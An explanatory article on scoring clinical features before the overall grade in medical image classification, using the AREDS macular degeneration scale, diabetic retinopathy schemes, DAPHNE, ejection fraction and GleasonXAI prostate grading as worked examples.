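# Scoring clinical features before the overall grade in medical image classification

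## Overall grades, the features behind them, and two ways to predict them

Doctors summarize the severity of many diseases in a single grade, which they assign from a medical image and use to decide on treatment and follow-up. They base the grade on features they are trained to look for, such as deposits at the back of the eye, bone spurs beside a knee joint, or badly formed glands in a slice of prostate. Software can score each feature and compute the grade from those scores, or it can predict the grade directly from the image. Many developers prefer to score the features first because a doctor can then compare each score with the image and dispute any that seem wrong.

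### One patient on the AREDS scale

A 70-year-old patient, for example, might have age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a disease of the central retina and a leading cause of vision loss. An ophthalmologist photographs the back of both eyes and looks for two features. Drusen are yellow-white deposits that build up between the retina's pigmented support layer and the membrane beneath it. Their size matters a good deal, and *Risk factors for progression of age‐related macular degeneration* classes drusen up to 63 micrometres across as small, those up to 125 as medium and anything wider as large. A few small ones are normal at this age. Pigmentary abnormalities are patches where the pigmented layer looks darker or paler than it should. This patient has large drusen in both eyes and a pigmentary abnormality in only the right eye.

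The ophthalmologist turns these findings into a number with the AREDS Simplified Severity Scale. AREDS, the Age-Related Eye Disease Study, was a long American trial of dietary supplements that also produced tens of thousands of graded retinal photographs. In *A simplified severity scale for age-related macular degeneration*, Ferris, Davis and colleagues (2005) used its records to find which easily seen features came before advanced disease, and large drusen and pigment changes stood out. Each eye gets one point for large drusen and one for any pigmentary abnormality, and the clinician adds the two eyes' points for a score from 0 to 4. The 70-year-old gets two points for the right eye and one for the left, for a total of 3. The clinician can judge drusen size without a measuring instrument by comparing the drusen with a large vein at the edge of the optic disc, which is about 125 micrometres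 wide.

The rule for medium drusen is easy to get wrong. Someone with no large drusen in either eye, but medium drusen in both, gets one point in total, and not one per eye; the points table in Harvard Medical School's *AMD Treatment Guidelines* has the same rule. Medium drusen in only one eye earn nothing. Suppose the largest druse in the patient's left eye measured 120 micrometres instead of 130. The left eye loses its point, the right eye still has large drusen (so the special rule doesn't apply), and the score drops to 2. If the right eye's drusen also turned out to be medium, the score would stay at 2: one point for medium drusen in both eyes and one for the pigment. As a formula:

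score = L(right) + L(left) + P(right) + P(left) + M

L is 1 for an eye with large drusen, P is 1 for an eye with a pigmentary abnormality, and M is 1 only if both eyes have medium drusen and neither has large ones.

*DeepSeeNet* (Peng, Dharssi and colleagues, 2018) gives the scale's five-year risks of late AMD in at least one eye as 0.4%, 3.1%, 11.8%, 25.9% and 47.3% for scores 0 to 4. Ferris and colleagues rounded them to 0.5%, 3%, 12%, 25% and 50% so that clinicians could remember them. Late AMD here means either the neovascular form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow, or central geographic atrophy, in which a patch of central retina dies. The patient with a score of 3 therefore has about a one-in-four chance of late disease within five years. If one druse were ten micrometres smaller, the score would fall to 2 and the estimated risk to about one in eight.

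*An Updated Simplified Severity Scale for Age-Related Macular Degeneration Incorporating Reticular Pseudodrusen* (Agron, Domalpally and colleagues, 2024) added reticular pseudodrusen to the scale. These deposits form a net-like pattern and lie on the opposite side of the pigmented layer from ordinary drusen. The updated scale also counts atrophy outside the centre of the retina as late disease. The old risks still hold for people without reticular pseudodrusen, but the risk is about double at most levels for people with them.

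| Score | Original five-year risk | 2024 update, no reticular pseudodrusen | 2024 update, with reticular pseudodrusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 26.7% | 58.7% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 50.0% | 72.2% |

So the 70-year-old's score of 3 could mean a risk of 27% or 59%, depending on a finding that the original scale leaves out. When Agron and colleagues checked the new version on participants from a second trial, AREDS2, the gap at score 3 was smaller but still large (27.7% versus 46.0%).

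Versions of the scale score late AMD differently. Harvard Medical School's table gives two points to an eye that already has neovascular AMD. Researchers who build grading software usually add a level 5 for anyone with late AMD in either eye. Chen, Keenan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Workflow, External Validation, and Development in Eye Disease Diagnosis*, call the scale the current standard of care. They use the 0-to-5 form, with late AMD as a third feature that the grader looks for in each eye.

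### The same photographs, two kinds of model

A two-stage model imitates the ophthalmologist's procedure. First, one or more neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples, predict from the photographs whether each eye has large drusen and whether it has pigmentary abnormality. Each prediction is a feature score. A scoring rule then turns the feature scores into the overall grade. For this scale, the rule is the sum given earlier. Peng and colleagues built DeepSeeNet, a two-stage model for this scale.

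An end-to-end model predicts the overall score directly from the two photographs. Training adjusts the model to match the overall scores attached to example photographs, and doesn't require labels for features such as drusen. For the 70-year-old, the model returns "3", perhaps with a probability for each level.

Five different combinations of findings add up to 3, including large drusen in both eyes with one pigment change, and medium drusen in both eyes with two pigment changes. An end-to-end model gives the same output for all five. In the first case, an ophthalmologist using a two-stage model can see that it scored the left eye as having large drusen, check the photograph, decide they are only medium, and change that score, which lowers the sum to 2. This correction works only if the model computes the grade from the feature scores alone. A network that predicts the drusen and the grade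 side by side, from the same internal signals, also displays feature scores, but editing them does not change the grade.

Developers of end-to-end models usually offer a saliency map instead. After training, they compute how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the model's output, and they display the pixels with the most effect as bright spots over the photograph. If the bright spots fall on drusen, that is reassuring. But the map marks places. The ophthalmologist can't read off it whether the model treated a spot as a large druse or a medium one, or how much the spot added to the score, and Peng and colleagues, who made such maps for their own system, warn that they don't fully explain a decision. Sometimes the places are wrong too. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist looked at 150 maps from a conventional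 network for three-dimensional scans. In 37 of them the map highlighted the slice with the lesion, and in none did it point to the lesion's core. (The paper's own model produced better maps.)

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of imaging software. Saliency maps and related methods are still the most common, appearing in 37 of the studies. Explanations in terms of named clinical findings appear in six. Only two of the 51 studies tested a model that first predicts the findings and then predicts the grade from them.

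### Where the idea came from

Scoring describable features first began outside medicine, before the current generation of neural networks. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for traits such as hair colour, glasses or a round jaw. A final classifier then compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, described 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes and used the descriptions to recognise animals for which the program had no training photographs. End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than these systems, and many researchers concluded that readable intermediate steps reduce accuracy.

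The approach returned in ophthalmology in 2018 with *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, by De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One network mapped the tissues in a three-dimensional retinal scan, and a second used that map to recommend how urgently to refer the patient. DeepSeeNet followed in the same year, with an explicit sum in place of the second network.

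The name "concept bottleneck model" comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), in which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues returned to what they presented as a simple, classic idea and applied it to knee x-rays and bird photographs. The developer takes an ordinary end-to-end network, resizes one layer to have one unit per named concept ("bone spurs", "joint space narrowing"), and adds a training penalty when a unit's output differs from the human label for its concept. The later layers receive only these concept scores. The prediction is written f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept scores and f turns the scores into the grade. The main difference from adding up AREDS points is that f is usually learned from data as well. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy close to that of end-to-end models, and the approach spread. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image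 Classification* (2025) lists uses on white blood cells, skin disease, retinal photographs and chest disease.

### The transparency argument

De Fauw and colleagues justify the intermediate step by saying that it follows the way clinicians work, separating the judgement about the scan from the decision about the patient. They say this lets a clinician inspect the tissue map instead of getting only a verdict. Peng and colleagues argue for DeepSeeNet in nearly the same words. Koh and colleagues add that a radiologist can ask what the grade would have been without the bone spur. This argument for preferring two-stage models has five premises.

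1. Clinicians can see the features in the image and agree on them. If two ophthalmologists can't settle whether the left eye has large drusen, neither can say that the model's score for that eye is wrong.
2. The overall grade follows from the feature scores by a rule that a reader can follow. With AREDS points, a patient could do the sum.
3. Going through the features costs little accuracy. Few hospitals would accept many more wrong grades in exchange for readable ones.
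4. Each feature score measures the feature it names. A "large drusen" score that in fact tracked the patient's age would still add up to a believable total.
5. Clinicians use the scores to catch errors. Somebody has to look at the values, notice the bad one and act on it.

If all five hold, clinicians can check the output case by case, and a hospital can audit it over time, feature by feature. Any of the five can also fail on its own. For example, an accurate model that simply adds up its feature scores may still have a drusen score that measures something other than drusen. Even a score that measures the right feature doesn't help if clinicians are too busy to read it.

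In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) described each computed tomography (CT) scan by its resemblance to 376,194 short findings extracted from radiology reports. They then identified the finding that weighed most in predicting each of 221 diagnoses from health records. A phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries weighed most for 20 of the diagnoses, including urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. An accuracy figure alone would not have shown that a prediction of depression relied on calcified arteries. The system isn't strictly a concept bottleneck model, because it has no separate slot for each finding.

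### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Researchers test a model or a clinician against a reference standard, the labels they treat as correct. For AREDS photographs, these labels are grades from trained readers at the University of Wisconsin. Suppose 30 of 100 eyes have large drusen according to the reference standard, and a model flags 24 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70.

Sensitivity is the share of eyes with the feature that the model flags, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Specificity is the share of eyes without the feature that the model does not flag, here 63 of 70, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged eyes that have the feature, here 24 of 31, and F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, here 0.79. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a random eye with the feature higher than a random eye without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is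 perfect.

Kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. The model and the reference standard agree on 87 of the 100 eyes, but with these proportions chance would give about 58, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.69. Peng and colleagues treat 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. Human graders also fell short of almost perfect agreement on these features in *Proposal of a Simpler Eye‐Level Risk Model Incorporating Reticular Pseudodrusen*, where they agreed on large drusen in 89% of cases (kappa 0.78) and on pigmentary abnormalities in 83% (kappa 0.65).

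RMSE, the root mean square error, is the typical distance between predicted and true grades, with large errors counting for more. A model that is one grade off on one knee in four and exact on the rest has an RMSE of 0.5. Dice measures how well two marked areas overlap, as twice the shared area divided by the sum of both areas. If a model and a grader each mark 100 pixels as drusen and 80 of those pixels are the same, Dice is 0.8. Dice is the same as the F1 score computed over pixels instead of eyes.

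## Choosing the features and the scoring rule

Before training a two-stage model, a developer needs a list of features and a rule for combining them. Whether specialists have already agreed on both depends mostly on what the model is supposed to predict. If they have, the developer can copy them from a guideline. Otherwise, the developer has to pick features that seem relevant, which may not be enough.

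### Grades that consist of features, and outcomes that don't

A rule-defined grade depends only on its features. The AREDS score, for example, is a sum of points. Pathologists calculate the activity score for fatty liver disease from a biopsy by scoring fat from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3 and swollen liver cells from 0 to 2, then adding the three numbers. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give an activity score of 4, whatever else the tissue shows. The severity scales for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, are also rule-defined.

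An independent target is a fact about the patient that doesn't depend on which features a reader sees. A radiologist describes a breast mass by its shape and edge, and a spiky edge raises the suspicion of cancer, but a pathologist makes the diagnosis by examining tissue. Some smooth masses turn out to be cancers, and some spiky ones are scars from old surgery. The AREDS score from 0 to 4 is rule-defined, but it helps to forecast an independent target, late AMD within five years.

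With a rule-defined grade, two ophthalmologists who apply the same rule and still disagree about the grade must disagree about some feature, so they can settle the matter by going back to the photograph. A model with perfect feature scores and the right rule makes no mistakes. With breast cancer, a radiologist can confirm every feature score and still have a wrong diagnosis. The image may also hold signs of cancer that nobody has named, which an end-to-end model is free to use and a two-stage model is not. (How much accuracy this costs in practice is a separate question, and a later section compares the numbers.)

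Concept bottleneck models assume that once you know the features c, the image x gives no further information about the target y. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) write this as y ⟂ x | c in *CBM-Bench*. The assumption is true by definition when a rule computes the grade from the features, but for a target defined independently of them it is a claim about the disease, and usually at least slightly false.

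Real labels don't always come from applying the grading rule. The most detailed retinopathy scale comes from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), an American trial. *Classification of diabetic retinopathy* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a grader scores 21 lesions in each of seven photographs and a computer program then assigns one of 14 levels. This two-stage system was in use long before neural networks scored the lesions. Researchers in Wisconsin tried a quicker method in which the grader looked at all seven photographs together and picked a level. On 4,604 eyes, the quick grade matched the ETDRS grade exactly 78.3% of the time. A model trained on quick grades learns graders' overall impressions, so even a perfect application of the rule would disagree with some of the training labels.

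### The same lesions under two retinopathy schemes

The ETDRS scale is too slow for a clinic, so most doctors use the international scale, which has five levels. About 30 specialists agreed on it at a workshop in 2002. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema Disease Severity Scales* (2002) explains why they chose its features. They wanted the levels to track the risk of the disease getting worse, and they insisted on including the two signs that best predicted proliferative retinopathy, the stage at which fragile new blood vessels grow. These signs are venous beading, where veins swell and narrow like a string of beads, and intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA), which are abnormal small vessels within the retina.

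England's screening programme uses its own scheme, which grades the retina from R0 to R3 and the macula, the retina's central area, as M0 or M1. Under the *Features-based grading outcomes guidance*, graders tick the features they see on a form, and software turns the ticks into a grade.

Suppose a grader looks at photographs of one eye of a patient with good vision and finds three microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the capillaries, which look like red dots), four blot haemorrhages (larger bleeds) and one hard exudate (a yellow fatty deposit), all outside the macula. The eye has no venous beading, IRMA or new vessels. The second row of the table gives this eye's grade under each scheme, with the referral advice for well-resourced countries from the International Council of Ophthalmology's *ICO Guidelines for Diabetic Eye Care* (2017). The other rows change one thing at a time.

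| Lesions | International scale | English scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Three microaneurysms only | Mild, no referral | R1 M0, annual screening |
| Three microaneurysms, four blot haemorrhages, one exudate | Moderate, refer | R1 M0, annual screening |
| The same, but eight blot haemorrhages | Moderate, refer | R2L M0, extra photographs |
| The second row plus venous beading in two quadrants | Severe, refer | R2H M0, hospital referral |

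In the second row, the patient would be referred to an ophthalmologist under the international scale but sent home for a year under the English scheme, for the same lesions. Both grades are correct because the rules differ. The international scale raises the grade to moderate for any sign beyond microaneurysms, while the English scheme allows up to seven blot haemorrhages before the grade changes.

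Yang and colleagues match the international "moderate" grade to three ETDRS levels, 35, 43 and 47. The *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* definitions give the risk of proliferative disease within a year as roughly 6%, 11% and 21% for those levels. English graders put level 35 in R1 and level 43 in R2, but the international grade combines all three levels. A scoring rule can therefore lose information even when every feature score is right.

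Either rule is harder to program than it looks. The International Council's table grades an eye with 20 haemorrhages in each quadrant as severe, but the table in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (Cleland, 2023) requires more than 20. A lone cotton wool spot, a pale patch where the retina has lost its blood supply, is R0 in England, but Cleland lists it among the signs of moderate disease. It fits no level in the Council's wording, because "mild" means microaneurysms only and "moderate" means microaneurysms with something else. Programmers may resolve these cases differently, so two systems that both claim to follow the international scale may give the same eye different grades.

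### DAPHNE, one set of detectors for both schemes

One set of feature scores should work for two grading schemes that use the same lesions. Al-Turk, Wawrzynski and colleagues (2021) tested this with the DAPHNE system in *Automated feature-based grading and progression analysis of diabetic retinopathy*. They argue that lesion detectors can stay the same when the scoring rule changes, whereas an end-to-end model needs new training photographs for every new scheme.

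DAPHNE first uses one network to set aside photographs too poor to read. Other networks then find the optic disc, the fovea (the centre of the macula) and the blood vessels. Next, detectors locate 13 kinds of lesion, from microaneurysms to new vessels. Finally, a random forest, a program that combines the outputs of many decision trees, produces the grade from the type, size and location of the lesions. For the detectors, the team used 2,340 photographs on which experts had marked lesions by hand. In one published example, DAPHNE found microaneurysms, a haemorrhage and exudates and graded the photograph moderate on the international scale and R1 on the UK one, the same split as in the second row of the table.

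The team tested the international grades on 28,680 photographs from Kenya and the UK grades on 10,026 from Saudi Arabia and 15,000 from China. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the number of levels between the two grades, so an error of three levels counts nine times as much as an error of one.

| Measure | International scale | UK scheme |
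|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Referable disease, sensitivity | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| Referable disease, specificity | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Proliferative disease, sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Proliferative disease, specificity | 86.7% | 87.1% |

Similar agreement under two grading schemes is decent evidence that lesion detection and grading can be done separately. The evidence would be stronger if human graders had graded the same photographs under both schemes, but the two sets of photographs came from different countries and cameras.

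The sensitivity figures also rest on a lenient definition. Al-Turk and colleagues count a true positive when the software finds at least one correct lesion of the kind that marks the true grade. If an eye had venous beading in three quadrants and dozens of haemorrhages, and DAPHNE found only one stretch of beading, the eye would still count as a true positive. That may be good enough for deciding whom to refer, but it doesn't show whether the list of lesions that a clinician sees is correct, and the paper gives no accuracy for each type of lesion.

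The perfect sensitivity for proliferative disease also came with many false alarms. Only 93 of the Kenyan photographs showed the disease, and a specificity of 86.7% means the system wrongly flagged more than 3,500 of the others. Al-Turk and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to overestimate severity.

The paper gives the total number of test photographs as 49,726, but the three parts of the test set add up to 53,706. For referable disease on another public dataset, the table gives a sensitivity of 92.2% and a specificity of 96.9%, while the text gives 81.1% and 92.8% at the high-specificity setting.

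The random forest also weakens the claim that DAPHNE can switch schemes without retraining. A random forest learns from graded examples, so each scheme needs its own examples, and the paper doesn't explain how they were obtained. A clinician can see which lesions DAPHNE found, but the steps from those lesions to a grade of "moderate" are harder to follow than a printed rule.

### What a feature score can look like

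The English rules use almost every form of feature score, and each lets a clinician check something different.

| Form | Example | What a clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | New vessels on the optic disc | A "yes", by looking at the disc. A "no" for a lesion that can occur anywhere takes a search of the whole photograph |
| Level | IRMA milder than a standard photograph, or at least as bad | The eye against the standard photograph |
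| Count | Eight or more blot haemorrhages | The total, by recounting, but not which spots the model included |
| Region | Exudate within one disc diameter of the fovea | The named place, in a few seconds |
| Segmentation map | Outline of each exudate, with a total area of at least half the optic disc | Every lesion separately, and any count, area or position worked out from the map |

The form of a feature score also limits which grading rules can use it. The English guidance, last updated in December 2025, splits R2 into a lower-risk group (R2L) and a higher-risk group (R2H), based partly on the severity of the IRMA and the number of quadrants with venous beading. A detector that reports only "IRMA present" was enough for the undivided R2, but it can't separate R2L from R2H. A developer who expects the rule to change should therefore score features in more detail than the current rule needs.

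Graders usually record reticular pseudodrusen, the deposits that Agron and colleagues added to the AREDS scale, only as present or absent. Mukherjee, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReticularNet*, trained a network to outline them on near-infrared images. A yes-or-no score treats all the affected eyes in the *ReticularNet* data alike, although the affected area ranged from 2 to 60 square millimetres and the number of lesions from 142 to 705. But outlining hundreds of lesions in every training image is slow, and Al-Turk and colleagues think this kind of labour is the main reason few others have built systems like their own.

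A feature score can also be a measurement in physical units, and then the scoring rule can cause trouble of its own. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, worked with ultrasound videos of the heart. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Cardiologists calculate it from the chamber's volume when full and its volume after the beat:

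ejection fraction = 100 × (full volume − emptied volume) / full volume

The ejection fraction is calculated by a fixed rule from a heart chamber's volume when full and its volume after contracting, so its feature list is complete. Han and Kim trained a model to output the two volumes and computed the ejection fraction from them. When they trained it on the ejection fraction alone, its average error was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for a model that predicted the ejection fraction directly. Neither is very good, since guessing the same value for everyone gives an error of 9.1. But the predicted full volumes were all between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres, while the true average was about 92.

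The ejection fraction is a ratio, so volumes of 120 and 60 millilitres give 50%, and so do 1.8 and 0.9. Training on the ratio alone did not penalise the model for predicting the wrong volumes. If a cardiologist noticed the absurd 1.8 and replaced it with the correct 120, the ejection fraction would jump from 50% to 99%, because the other volume would still be 0.9. When Han and Kim also trained the model on volumes in millilitres, its average error on the full volume fell from 89.8 to 25.8 millilitres, while the error in the ejection fraction rose by 0.4 points.

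### What the list leaves out

A finding that is not on the feature list cannot affect a two-stage model's grade. Researchers call a list complete if it holds everything relevant to the target, so completeness depends on the target. Yang and colleagues point out that the standard retinopathy photographs cover only about 30% of the retina, and that the grading scales leave out eyesight, nerve cell damage and blood sugar control. These omissions don't matter for computing the grade, but they matter a lot for predicting who will lose their sight.

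Even a grade defined by rules can depend on information the photograph doesn't show. In England, a microaneurysm close to the fovea counts towards M1 only if the patient's vision is 6/12 or worse, and a model given only the photograph doesn't have that measurement.

One way to measure completeness is to compare a classifier's accuracy using only the feature scores with its accuracy using everything a network has extracted from the image. Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time, and the classifier is right 90% of the time with the network's full internal signal and 87% with the feature scores alone. The features then recover 37 of the 40 points above chance, or about 0.93. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) reports a score of 0.93 for chest x-rays, using a measure of this kind. It also reports 0.92 for a set of rotated handwritten digits, where the features could not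 separate 4s with an open top from 7s with a nearly vertical stroke, because whoever wrote the list had assumed that a 7 has a slanted one. However, if the network itself overlooks a sign in the x-ray, the features can look complete without it.

Developers disagree about what to do when the list of features is incomplete. Leakage is information about the grade, other than the named feature, that a feature score carries to the second stage. Most researchers treat it as a defect, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues for allowing it. Real lists are nearly always incomplete, the paper argues, so a model that blocks all leakage is less accurate than it could be. For example, if nobody listed "scales" as a feature, such a model will struggle to recognise reptiles. Allowing leakage has a serious drawback in medicine, because a clinician can't check or correct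 information that has no name.

When a relevant feature is missing from the list, passing extra information from the image to the final step may not recover the lost accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested three kinds of model that do this on generated pictures of robots, with one relevant feature, the shape of the feet, left off the list. All three could in principle have made up for the omission, but none did better than an ordinary end-to-end network, even after the researchers corrected the features on the list. One of the three encoded the foot shape clearly enough for a simple test to identify it with 99% accuracy, but made little use of it.

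The other remedy is to find the missing feature and add it, as Agron and colleagues did with reticular pseudodrusen when they revised the AREDS scale in 2024. *Reticular Pseudodrusen* (2022) had reported that eyes with these deposits progressed to late AMD at about 2.5 times the rate of other eyes, on a more detailed nine-step scale, and about five times the rate at the scale's lower levels. The finding was weaker in the second trial, AREDS2, where the extra risk per person was small enough to be due to chance, but the paper still recommended adding the deposits to the scales.

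Agron and colleagues made their two changes one after the other, so the effect of leaving out reticular pseudodrusen can be seen separately. With only the wider definition of late disease, the five-year risk at score 3 was 32.2%. When they also separated people by whether they had reticular pseudodrusen, the risk was 58.7% with the deposits and 26.7% without. The single figure had therefore been too high for people without the deposits and far too low for people with them. Together, the three figures imply that roughly one person in six at that score had the deposits. Better scoring of drusen or pigment could not have distinguished the two groups.

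Ophthalmologists struggle to see reticular pseudodrusen in ordinary colour photographs. *Deep Learning Automated Detection of Reticular Pseudodrusen from Fundus Autofluorescence Images* (Keenan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) took its reference standard from autofluorescence images, which record the retina's own faint glow and show the deposits better. Four ophthalmologists looking for the deposits in colour photographs had kappas of 0.11 to 0.18 against that standard, barely better than chance, while a neural network reached 0.47. Agron and colleagues used software to find the deposits in the AREDS colour photographs. A two-stage model that does the same has a more complete list of features, but most clinicians cannot check its score for the deposits against the photograph.

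Optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section, solves much of this problem. In *Proposal of a Simpler Eye‐Level Risk Model*, two optometrists used it to look for the deposits. They agreed 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90, which was better than their agreement on large drusen.

The revised scale is also longer, with up to nine observations and ten risk categories. *Proposal of a Simpler Eye‐Level Risk Model Incorporating Reticular Pseudodrusen* tested which observations a clinician could drop, using records of 269 patients in Sydney. Four were enough to predict late AMD in one eye as well as the full scale did: large drusen, pigmentary abnormalities and reticular pseudodrusen in that eye, and late AMD in the other. Without reticular pseudodrusen, the other three gave a lower AUC of 0.65 at three years, although with so few patients the differences disappeared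 from the fourth year on.

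## Labelling the features and training a model to score them

A model learns to score a feature from images that clinicians have labelled. If several clinicians label the same image, the developer can also test the first premise of the transparency argument, that clinicians see the same features and agree on them. Human graders agreed fairly well on the AREDS features, but pathologists agreed much less on some features of prostate cancer, including one they use to judge how dangerous a tumour is.

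### Nine descriptions of prostate cancer

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how far its glands have lost their normal shape. The Gleason system currently uses three patterns. Pattern 3 cancer still forms separate glands, pattern 4 forms fused or badly shaped ones, and pattern 5 hardly forms glands. In a small tissue sample, the overall grade is the sum of the most widespread pattern and the highest pattern, so a sample that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 7.

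Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, describe GleasonXAI, a two-stage model that outlines features in the tissue and works out the Gleason pattern from them. They used 1,015 images of small discs of prostate tissue and involved 54 pathologists from ten countries, who had a median of 15 years' experience. For each image, one to six pathologists had outlined the areas of each Gleason pattern. Three more pathologists then marked the features they saw inside those outlines, using a fixed list. Each feature belongs to one pattern, so the pattern can be looked up from the feature.

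| Gleason pattern | Feature | Kappa among three pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Individual, separate glands | 0.71 |
| 3 | Compressed or angular glands | 0.15 |
| 4 | Poorly formed glands | 0.53 |
| 4 | Cribriform glands (sheets of cells with several holes, like a sieve) | 0.43 |
| 4 | Glomeruloid glands (a tuft of cells hanging inside a gland) | 0.33 |
| 5 | Solid groups of tumour cells | 0.55 |
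| 5 | Cords of cells | 0.53 |
| 5 | Comedonecrosis (dead cells in the middle of a tumour cluster) | 0.35 |
| 5 | Single cells | 0.18 |

These figures come from the supplement to the 2024 preprint of the same title. They are values of Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more people, and are based only on whether each pathologist used the label anywhere in the image. The article's main text swaps the values for compressed glands and single cells. Agreement also varied between the groups of three. Mittmann and colleagues give a range of −0.05 to 0.86 across groups and features, but the lowest value in the preprint's table is −0.13. A negative kappa means the pathologists agreed less often than expected by chance.

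They agreed more closely on the Gleason patterns, with kappas of 0.78, 0.68 and 0.79 for patterns 3, 4 and 5. But they could see the outlined pattern as they worked, which probably raised those figures.

The pathologists had chosen from 32 finer phrases, which the team then merged into the nine features. Kappa was 0.02 for one of the phrases, "well-formed, relatively uniform" glands with evenly spaced openings. A developer who wants detailed features in case the scoring rule changes may therefore find that clinicians can't label them consistently. Agreeing on location was harder still. At least two of the three pathologists agreed on the Gleason pattern for 97.5% of the tissue's pixels, on which of the nine features was present for 86.4%, and on the finer phrase for 67.8%.

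### Turning three opinions into one label

The usual way to combine several people's labels is a majority vote. The alternative is a soft label, which records the share of people who chose each option. The table shows both for two example pixels.

| Three pathologists' labels | Majority-vote label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| Solid groups, solid groups, comedonecrosis | Solid groups | 2/3 solid groups, 1/3 comedonecrosis |
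| Cribriform, poorly formed, benign | None, so the pixel is left out | 1/3 each |

During training, the network gives each pixel a probability for every feature and receives a penalty for missing the label. A common penalty is cross-entropy:

penalty = − (sum over features of label share × log of predicted probability)

For the first pixel, the majority-vote penalty is −log p(solid groups), which is lowest when the network gives solid groups a probability of 1. The soft-label penalty is −2/3 log p(solid groups) − 1/3 log p(comedonecrosis), which is lowest when the network gives solid groups 2/3 and comedonecrosis 1/3, so only this penalty trains the network to predict any comedonecrosis there.

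Majority voting on the second pixel discards the fact that two of the three pathologists chose a pattern 4 feature. Summing the soft label by pattern keeps it, giving pattern 4 a value of 2/3. Pixels with no majority made up 13.6% of the tissue. In most of them, one pathologist had called the spot benign and the other two had usually picked different features of the same pattern.

Majority voting affects rare findings most, because it discards any label that only one of the three pathologists gave. Of the pixels that at least one pathologist marked as comedonecrosis, single cells, glomeruloid glands or compressed glands, only one pathologist had marked 88% to 95%. A majority vote therefore deletes about nine-tenths of the labels for these features, three of which were already the rarest in the dataset.

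Mittmann and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by macro Dice, the average of the Dice scores for each class, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The table gives macro Dice for the final map of Gleason patterns, with one column for models trained on the nine features and another for models trained directly on the patterns. "Dice" in the first column is a training penalty based on overlap, which also gives each class equal weight.

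| Labels and penalty | Trained on features | Trained on patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, cross-entropy | 0.625 | 0.733 |
| Majority vote, cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.722 |
| Soft, Dice | 0.711 | 0.688 |
| Majority vote, Dice | 0.610 | 0.694 |

The article highlights the drop from 0.625 to 0.168. The lower score is only slightly better than the roughly 0.13 that, by the preprint's figures, a model would get by giving every pixel the most common label. But much of the drop came from combining majority votes with cross-entropy, which lets a network do well by concentrating on common classes. With the Dice penalty, the model trained on majority votes reached 0.610, although its results varied a lot between training runs. For the models trained directly on patterns, the choice of label made little difference, as expected when pathologists mostly agree.

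### What GleasonXAI learned

The version that Mittmann and colleagues chose, with soft labels and the Dice penalty, had an ordinary Dice score of 0.713 on the Gleason patterns. A model trained directly on the patterns with the same penalty scored 0.691. They conclude that explaining the grade did not reduce accuracy. That comparison is a little generous, because the best model trained directly on the patterns reached 0.736. Scoring the features first gave a result about 0.02 lower than that on a test set of roughly 150 images, so it is fair to say that the two approaches matched.

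The feature maps were much less accurate than the pattern maps. GleasonXAI's macro Dice was 0.711 for the three patterns and benign tissue, but only 0.367 for the features. Mistaking cribriform glands for poorly formed ones doesn't affect the grade, since both are pattern 4, but it makes the explanation wrong.

A map that displays only the likeliest feature can hide comedonecrosis, which pathologists need for assessing risk. One of the studies that Mittmann and colleagues cite links it to worse outcomes after surgery. GleasonXAI consistently ranked it second or lower among the possible labels. Over half the pixels that one pathologist had marked as comedonecrosis were also labelled "solid groups of tumour cells" by another, as in the first example pixel. A network that reproduced that pixel's soft label perfectly would give comedonecrosis a probability of 1/3, so the map would not show it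 there.

Mittmann and colleagues point out that the grade is still reliable, because both features belong to pattern 5 and the model rarely misses pattern 5. But a pathologist relying on the feature map would not see the comedonecrosis. The researchers suggest displaying every feature whose probability passes a threshold, though they did not test this.

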